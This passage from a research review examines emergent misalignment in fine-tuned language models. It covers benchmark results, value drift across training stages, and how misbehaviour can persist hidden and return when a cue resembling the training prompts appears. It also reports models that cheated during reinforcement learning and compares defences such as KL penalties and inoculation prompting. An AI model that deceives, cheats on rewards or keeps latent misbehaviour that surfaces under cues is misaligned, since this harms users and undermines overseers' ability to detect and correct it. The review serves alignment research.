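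Domingues and colleagues also found 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical misalignment rates on the eight open questions from the insecure-code study. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 in their loss on at least one behaviour. The largest gap within a pair was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they tested the same fine-tune on different samples of items. Averaged over the eight models, for instance, fine-tuning on insecure code and on a set of wrong maths answers both scored zero on the open questions, but the insecure code caused a loss of 0.18 on discrimination and the maths answers caused a loss of 0.31 on deception.

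This counts against the idea that one number describes what a fine-tune did to a model's values. It is weaker evidence against persona switching than it seems, because the two fine-tunes in a pair often started from different models, with different Assistant personas and perhaps different villain personas. Deception, the benchmark's least reliable measure, was also the largest mismatch in 63% of the pairs with big gaps, so much of the result depends on it. The most misaligned fine-tunes had more similar profiles. That could mean heavier training settles on one character, though Domingues and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect.

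Bad training can affect parts of a single named value very differently. The sycophancy score combines three tests. The loss was 0.248 for tailoring political answers to the user's stated views, 0.125 for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and 0.005 for abandoning a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Counting these as three values instead of one would show more independent movement, so the participation ratio depends partly on how researchers divide up behaviour before measuring it.

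### Values that training never exercises

The matched controls are the most direct test of disuse, because their good data gave the models no more practice at most of the other values than the bad data did. Yet the average loss was 0.233 after bad data and −0.023 after good data, so the controls behaved slightly better than the original models.

The improvement on deception may not be a fair test, because giving accurate answers is practice at honesty. The results for abusive content and anti-human sentiment are more convincing. Correct advice about car repairs gives a model no practice at refusing to write insults or rejecting the idea that AI should escape human oversight, yet both behaviours stayed within 0.002 of their original level after fine-tuning on good data.

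Ministral had an average value loss of 0.275 after training on the secure code control, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code is the only control that doesn't reuse the prompts of its bad counterpart, so fine-tuning this model on code could itself be the cause.

These results rule out rapid loss through disuse under mild training. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA without weight decay, so unused weights could not have slowly decayed. It is still unknown whether values fade in much longer runs or when training updates every weight.

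The flat controls are hard to reconcile with the loss of refusals in Guo and colleagues' models after 100 harmless examples, unless the controls' milder training settings explain the difference. A higher learning rate alone doesn't seem to make models malicious. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on fiction and on ordinary data about medicine, finance, customer support and cybersecurity. They used LoRA with a learning rate twenty times that of Domingues and colleagues. They found only traces of emergent misalignment, on certain types of question, after training on the finance and fiction data.

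But their test used mainly open questions, not harmful requests, so the model could have lost many of its refusals without the results showing it. In that case, both findings would be correct, and intensive harmless training would weaken refusals but leave most other behaviour unchanged.

The bad fine-tunes in EMERGE seem to have had nearly the opposite effect. No model's overall refusal rate changed by more than about 6 points on average, and in three models it rose slightly, so most of the new bad answers probably replaced good answers rather than refusals.

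This reconciliation will remain uncertain until someone trains the EMERGE controls with all weights unfrozen, at Guo and colleagues' higher learning rate, and measures all eight behaviours. An increase only in dangerous and weapons-related content would favour routing failure or the loss of a separate refusal component. If discrimination and deception also increased, harmless training would be having a broader effect.

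### How much the rates depend on the judge

Small misalignment rates deserve some suspicion because they can depend on how answers are scored. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers in several ways, changing the judge model and whether an answer exactly on the cut-off counted. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much misalignment harmless but unusual data can cause. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, and separately on 200 correct answers involving excrement. On the eight open questions, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. Another group's model trained on insecure code had scored 4.0%. Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, which could be weaker safety training, lost ability or a change of persona. But a study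 that reports 5% misalignment without a matched control may be measuring the effect of unusual data in general.

Some misaligned answers in such studies aren't malicious. When Hao and Andrews read the answers the standard judge had marked as misaligned, they found models replying to serious questions with database queries or rambling fiction. One model trained on customer-service dialogues told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, apparently because it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. After they told the judge what the model had been trained on and asked it to ignore such cases, the misalignment rates fell.

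EMERGE avoids some of these problems. It scores each behaviour separately, excludes the training subject and uses two judges, which ranked the eight models in the same order. When the cut-offs were changed, the average loss typically varied by only 3% to 12% for every model that had a meaningful loss. The averages are therefore fairly trustworthy, but claims about one value in one model are less so, especially since Domingues and colleagues trained each model on each dataset only once.

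### What later stages of training keep

Ordinary post-training may be better evidence of which values last, since most training data aren't designed to be bad. But the main studies of it use "value" to mean a position on a contested question rather than a tendency to act well or badly, so their results are only indirect evidence about honesty or care for users.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked such positions in Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At regular points during training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, changed the positions early. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose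 by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

This difference was largely predictable from the data. Although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

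The next stage, preference training, shows a model pairs of better and worse answers. With two standard datasets, it changed the models' positions less than the previous stage did. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal. That seems slightly too strong, since one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27. They think the changes were small because the better and worse answers usually took the same position and differed mainly in style.

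One experiment used 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the data favoured support, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised support on immigration by 0.53. Another method, PPO, left it unchanged, probably because it penalises moving away from the starting model. A value can therefore survive a later training stage because nothing in the data opposes it, or because the training method limits change.

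Olmo 3 7B Instruct's developers released the model after every training stage, so its values can be compared from one stage to the next. In a ranking of 265 values, the largest changes came during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and during DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers a program could check, changed the ranking least. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened values related to safety, and DPO then weakened many of them.

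Those safety values moved together, partly because the test measured many of them through refusals. They still tended to move together in a version of the test designed to avoid refusals, though less strongly. This pattern resembles the common factor in EMERGE, but it appeared within a single model, so differences in susceptibility between models can't explain it. A general shift in caution could produce the same pattern without any change of character.

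Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mix of opinions more precisely in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They chose survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained three base models on eleven versions of the data, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance, so a corpus with 70% Democratic answers produced a model that gave the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time.

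The models also moved towards the majority group on questions that the training hadn't covered. Most of this movement happened as the group's share rose from 30% to 70%, with little change beyond that. Persona switching fits this pattern well. If each answer is evidence about what sort of person is speaking, a clear majority may be enough to identify that person, who would also have opinions on other subjects. A shared component for political leaning would also fit, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from this experiment.

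Whether a preference survived further training depended heavily on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed every preference that Liu and colleagues had created in Llama-3.1-8B. Balanced data had little effect with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needed a clear majority of opposing answers to undo a strong preference. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, no mix of opinions restored balance.

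Preferences that looked the same could also differ in how well they survived further training. After three stages of training, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on the opposing group's answers. Models that had leaned the same way in the first and last stages switched sides on 25% to 28% of the questions where they had agreed with their preferred group. Models whose lean had reversed during the three stages switched on 62% to 83%. Testing the models before the extra fine-tuning wouldn't have revealed this difference, so the order in which a model learned its values may help predict which ones last.

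Another of their experiments is relevant to disuse. They had models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings answer the same 5,000 questions about maths, common sense or general knowledge, and trained smaller student models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the student picked up some of its teacher's leaning. None of the questions asked for an opinion, so both students had equally little practice at expressing opinions. The difference between them came from something in the answers, as it did in the EMERGE controls.

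These experiments show that the content of the data predicts a model's later positions fairly well. Bhatia and colleagues compared datasets with different positions, and Liu and colleagues varied which side the answers took. None of the experiments varied how often training exercises a value the model already has, so they don't show whether frequency also predicts later positions.

A direct test would fine-tune models on harmless datasets of the same size that include 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 questions that tempt the model to lie, each with an honest answer. If disuse causes value loss, models trained on more of these questions should retain more honesty but no more care for users. If the honest answers strengthen the Assistant as a character, those models should retain more of both.

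## Whether values can be protected or recovered

If bad training only makes a model more likely to play a villain, a little good training should reverse it, and the lost values should return together. Wang and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned it again on secure code and, in a separate run, on correct health advice. Each run took 35 steps of four examples, or 140 examples, although the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer, and health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

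The health result distinguishes the two explanations better. Correct health advice gives a model no practice at rejecting crime or AI takeover, so component pruning doesn't explain why its answers on those topics improved too. Persona switching does, even if each example only slightly favors the Assistant. In the invented example from the first section, moving the villain's weight from 0.30 back to 0.02 divides its odds by 21. For 140 examples to produce that change, each would only have to be about 2% more likely under the Assistant than under the villain.

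Recovery wasn't complete. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another subject mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour, while good data from the same subject comes closer to undoing the original training. They don't claim that other kinds of misalignment would be this easy to remove.

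The repair may not last, either. *An Emergent Mirage* describes a Qwen2.5-14B model trained on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again. The abstract also attributes most of the rapid repair to answer length, but the paper's results still show misalignment falling during the safe phase. Nadaf reads the results the same way in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

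### Relearning as another explanation

A network can also quickly relearn something it has really lost. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained a small model, DistilBERT, to pick out names in text. They then zeroed the weights of the half of its neurons most associated with place names. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data. The concept had moved to other neurons, often in earlier layers, and some of these had already responded to similar concepts.

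Earlier training can help a model relearn something it seems to have forgotten. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a small Qwen model invented facts, then trained it on about 3,000 others until it had partly forgotten the first set. The model needed about 0.7 fewer updates to relearn a forgotten fact than to learn a new one, even when the new fact used names and answers it had already seen. The saving was about 18% of the updates needed for a completely new fact, but that took only about four updates, so learning was fast either way.

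The speed of recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a value survived. A more useful test would compare the model with a similar one that never had the value, which Wang and colleagues didn't do. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) found that networks needed less retraining on a task the more often they had learned it. Developers train good behaviour into an assistant with many examples, so that behaviour might return quickly even after real damage.

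The fact that recovery spread from health advice to other subjects is better evidence for persona switching, but it isn't decisive. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examined models that researchers had deliberately made to forget material. Retraining on that material restored performance fastest, but retraining on unrelated data also helped. So recovery can apparently spread even when no change of persona is involved.

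Steering avoids the problem because it changes no weights, so the model can't relearn anything. Vetter and colleagues subtracted a feature related to megalomaniacal declarations from misaligned versions of Gemma 2, and misalignment fell to about 1% in the medical, legal and security models. The machinery for acceptable answers must therefore have survived. Across all the features they tried, the security models were the hardest to repair.

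### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Good training should make a villain persona unlikely without deleting it, so a suitable prompt might bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) after three common treatments: mixing good data into the bad data, training on good conversations afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as one telling the model to answer trivia questions wrongly. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model, hoping the behaviour will disappear with it.

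The researchers asked the eight questions from the insecure-code study both in their ordinary form and with a cue that resembled the training prompts. The table also includes the earlier dataset in which users ask for insecure code for a class.

| Treatment | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
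| Mixture with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good conversations after insecure code | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Users ask for the insecure code | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Inoculation, wrong answers written by another model | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 21.6% |
| Inoculation, wrong answers written by the model itself | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 11.6% |

In the last two rows, the cue was the inoculation prompt itself. The original GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers with that prompt, so simple obedience to an instruction doesn't explain the results.

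Diluting the bad data hardly affected the cued rate. In GPT-4o, the rate was only slightly higher (25.0%) when nine-tenths of the data was insecure code. Later training on good conversations worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41%. That is above the original model's 0%, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar pattern, but this is weak evidence that later good training merely hides the problem.

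The earlier model with two adjustable numbers suggests why the order matters. In that model, $u$ makes answers worse on every subject, while $v$ makes them worse only when the model detects the training subject. With a detection signal of 0.5, bad training alone gives $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.4$. If later good training on other subjects reduces $u$ to zero and leaves $v$ unchanged, answers in the training subject still have a badness of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If the good data are present from the start, $u$ has to stay near zero, so all the badness must come from $v$, and the badness of those answers stays at 1.

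This can't be the whole explanation, because code probably gives a stronger signal. With a signal of 3, later training would leave a badness of 0.9, but very little remained in GPT-4o, which suggests that the good conversations also weakened the part specific to code.

Inoculated models sometimes showed the unwanted behaviour more strongly when given the inoculation prompt than models trained without inoculation did. Without inoculation, models trained on the biography of a notorious historical figure claimed to be him 31% of the time when the question used the format of the training data. Inoculation almost eliminated this in most training runs, but repeating the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Misaligned answers to the eight questions rose much less, from 6% to 13%, so the model's claimed identity did not reliably predict its behaviour.

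Harmless prompts with similar wording, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, could also bring bad behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt recovered more of the suppressed behaviour when its activations were closer to those of the inoculation context, and that similarity in activations predicted recovery better than similarity in text. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training, found the same weakness. On tests unlike the training data, cues raised misalignment from 0.17 to between 0.27 and 0.37.

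Some versions of inoculation leave less of the unwanted behavior in the model. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after ordinary training on wrong trivia answers, but 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning. That reasoning often states an innocent purpose, such as playing along with a game. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared a "stratified" version with the standard one, using prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. Models trained with the stratified version showed less of the trait in all 36 comparisons, although three of the differences could be due to chance.

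Cues can also matter outside small experiments. *Conditional misalignment* cites work at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed their misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Anthropic also uses inoculation prompting to train Claude and reports that it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in that setting.

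### Characters that depend on the context

Component pruning doesn't predict these results, since a lost value should also be missing on ordinary questions. Losing only some separate machinery for honesty in coding contexts wouldn't explain them either, because the cued models misbehave on many topics. Each value would need its own coding version, and all of those versions would have to fail together.

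A better reply, based on shard theory, is that a cue might stop the influence behind a value from activating. But the influence would still exist, so this is closer to routing failure than to pruning.

The simplest form of persona switching also has trouble. It says that training changes only how much weight each character has, while the effect of a prompt on those weights stays the same. Yet the cues did almost nothing to the original models, so training must have changed how strongly they favour the villain. One way to write this is

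$$\log\frac{p_V(x)}{p_A(x)} = b + w\,c(x)$$

where $p_V(x)$ and $p_A(x)$ are the weights of the villain and the Assistant on prompt $x$, and $c(x)$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't. Bad data can raise $b$, which makes the villain more likely everywhere, or $w$, which makes it more likely only with the cue. Good conversations that never contain the cue keep $b$ low but give no information about $w$.

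In the GPT-4o mixture with 20% insecure code, the cue raised misalignment from under 0.4% to 22.3%. If the villain persona always misbehaves and the Assistant persona never does, the cue must have multiplied the odds of the villain persona by at least 70.

Allowing the personas' weights to depend on context makes persona switching easier to fit to any result, but it still predicts that the cue will bring out the same villain, with the same profile of bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* describes the cued behaviour as equally broad, but its overall rates combine eight questions and can't show whether the profile is the same. Results on some individual questions count against a single villain. When GPT-4o was asked what it would wish for, cued misalignment was higher at an intermediate share of insecure code than at a larger one, and the difference held across six training runs at each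 share. If more bad data simply gave one villain more weight, misalignment should not fall on any question.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to show the model good answers when the cue is present. Mai and Kaczér (2026) did this in *ContextLift* with Qwen2.5-7B models trained on bad security, legal and medical advice. They added good examples equal to 20% of the bad data. For half of these examples, they took a sentence, usually about the user's situation, from a random training prompt and added it to an unrelated question. They left the good answer unchanged.

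| Good data added | Without a cue, all three subjects | Security cue | Legal cue | Medical cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34–38% | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General examples | 1.9–5.6% | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with a sentence from the training prompts | 1.2–6.0% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating the same good examples without the extra sentence didn't help. Sentences from everyday conversations sharply reduced the cued rates, to between 6.0% and 22.3%. Training the model to answer well after any description of a user's situation seems to have mattered more than training it on the particular subject.

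With this protection, the models still gave bad advice at least 93% of the time when asked about the subject they had trained on, but a related sentence in the prompt was much less likely to trigger it. Mai and Kaczér describe the original problem as a spurious correlation, in which the model learns to choose its persona from the context instead of the request. The experiment supports the claim about context more than the claim about personas, since a model could also learn when to give bad answers without representing a character.

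### Protecting behaviour, parts or character

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several protections that a developer could apply during fine-tuning. Two of them protect behaviour directly. One mixes in general examples of good answers, equal to 5% of the training data. The other adds a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs:

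$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi_\theta(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and new models give to the next word $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the KL divergence, which is zero if the models agree exactly. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.51.

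A third protection comes closest to protecting the model's internal parts, because it penalises changes in activations. The other two, preventative steering with an "evil" persona vector and inoculation prompting, target the model's character.

The first two columns of results below are simple averages over Qwen2.5-7B models trained on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The second shows how well the models learned the narrow bad behaviour. A high number is better there, because a protection that blocks this learning may also block harmless learning. The last two columns measure harmless learning directly, using algebra problems that swap the meanings of the operators and reinforcement learning on maths in a smaller model.

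| Protection | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the training subject | Algebra accuracy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% | not reported |
| "Evil" vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
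| General examples, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
| General examples, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | not reported |

Selected good examples gave the best overall result, reducing misalignment almost as much as the "evil" vector without its drawbacks. The vector left maths accuracy well below the model's 66.3% before any training. A model steered towards evil during reinforcement learning may also write too few good answers to learn from. Inoculation worked better in a 32-billion-weight model than in this one, but there it also interfered with learning the narrow behaviour.

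The activation penalty had no effect, but this is only weak evidence against component pruning. The models learned the narrow bad behaviour as well with the penalty as without it, so the penalty may have been too weak to protect any component. Earlier attempts to protect parts of a model, such as freezing safety weights, also mostly failed.

Kaczér and colleagues selected good examples much as someone who accepted persona switching would. They favoured answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. If training is inference about character, those answers are the strongest evidence that the character is the Assistant. Selecting examples this way roughly halved the remaining misalignment, though it made almost no difference on security advice (1.4% against 1.3%). The method would also make sense without characters, since it requires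 only that good and bad models assign different probabilities to the same answers.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues had less success with mixing in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and added about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. These improved alignment on general questions only when given more weight, which made the model worse at learning the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples achieved a better balance between alignment and learning the task.

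Kaczér and colleagues succeeded with about 270 good examples, so the number of examples can't explain the disagreement. Their variety might, because Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more diverse set. Azarbal and colleagues also used a much stricter standard. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 80 out of 100, while Kaczér and colleagues used a cut-off of 30, so an answer that scored 50 would fail only the stricter standard.

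The two KL penalties were also applied to different data. Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the new training data, so it resisted whatever that data taught, including the swapped operators. Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs to the separate good examples, which left the model freer to change on the medical task. The penalty probably provides more information per example than mixing does, because it uses the original model's probabilities for every possible next word, while an example answer shows only one word at each position.

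These rankings could change if researchers tested every protection with cues. General examples did very well in this comparison, but the same kind of examples left cued misalignment of up to 58% in Mai and Kaczér's experiments. An "evil" vector might leave a weakness similar to that of an inoculation prompt, since both supply the bad trait from outside during training. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test for this.

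### What a successful defence reveals about the cause

A defence can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. Training on good examples could reduce misalignment by giving the Assistant persona more weight, by repairing damaged components, or by teaching the model where its new behaviour doesn't apply. Protections aimed specifically at character are more informative about why values are lost, especially if they leave intact the narrow behaviour that fine-tuning taught.

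In Nadaf's experiment, removing a persona subspace throughout training prevented misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and later edits to the weights failed. Nadaf also describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction throughout training on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction, and the model still learned to write the code. The broad misbehaviour therefore depended partly on something that writing insecure code didn't require. Component pruning doesn't obviously explain this, because removing a direction shouldn't protect components from being overwritten.

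Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, tried to strengthen the existing character instead. They trained three models to recognise their own writing, either before or after bad training, which helped both prevent and reverse misalignment. For prevention, it was the only method that consistently helped without making any measure worse. The other methods trained models on correct answers in the same subject, general knowledge or word counting, so harmless training in general doesn't explain the benefit. They conclude that bad training destabilises the good character rather than installing a coherent bad one. This conclusion fits less well with the asymmetry between losing the Assistant character and gaining a villainous one, since subtracting Assistant features from GPT-4o had only a limited ability to make it malicious.

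A toy experiment by Azarbal and colleagues shows that a narrow change in training can have broad effects even when no character is involved. They taught a small Gemma model to name a colour for each combination of a trigger word and a point in space, then changed the rule only for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero, worse than guessing among three colours, so the model had apparently applied the new rule to those words too instead of just forgetting the old one.

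Adding examples of the old rule for one other word mostly repaired only that word. With five words from one category, the repair began to spread to categories that weren't in the data. Words about negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the changed one, were the hardest to repair, and examples of them helped the other categories least. Persona switching predicts that values will be lost broadly after narrow training and recovered broadly from a few examples. Both patterns also appeared with this rule about colours, which involves no villainous persona, so neither is enough to show that a persona is responsible.
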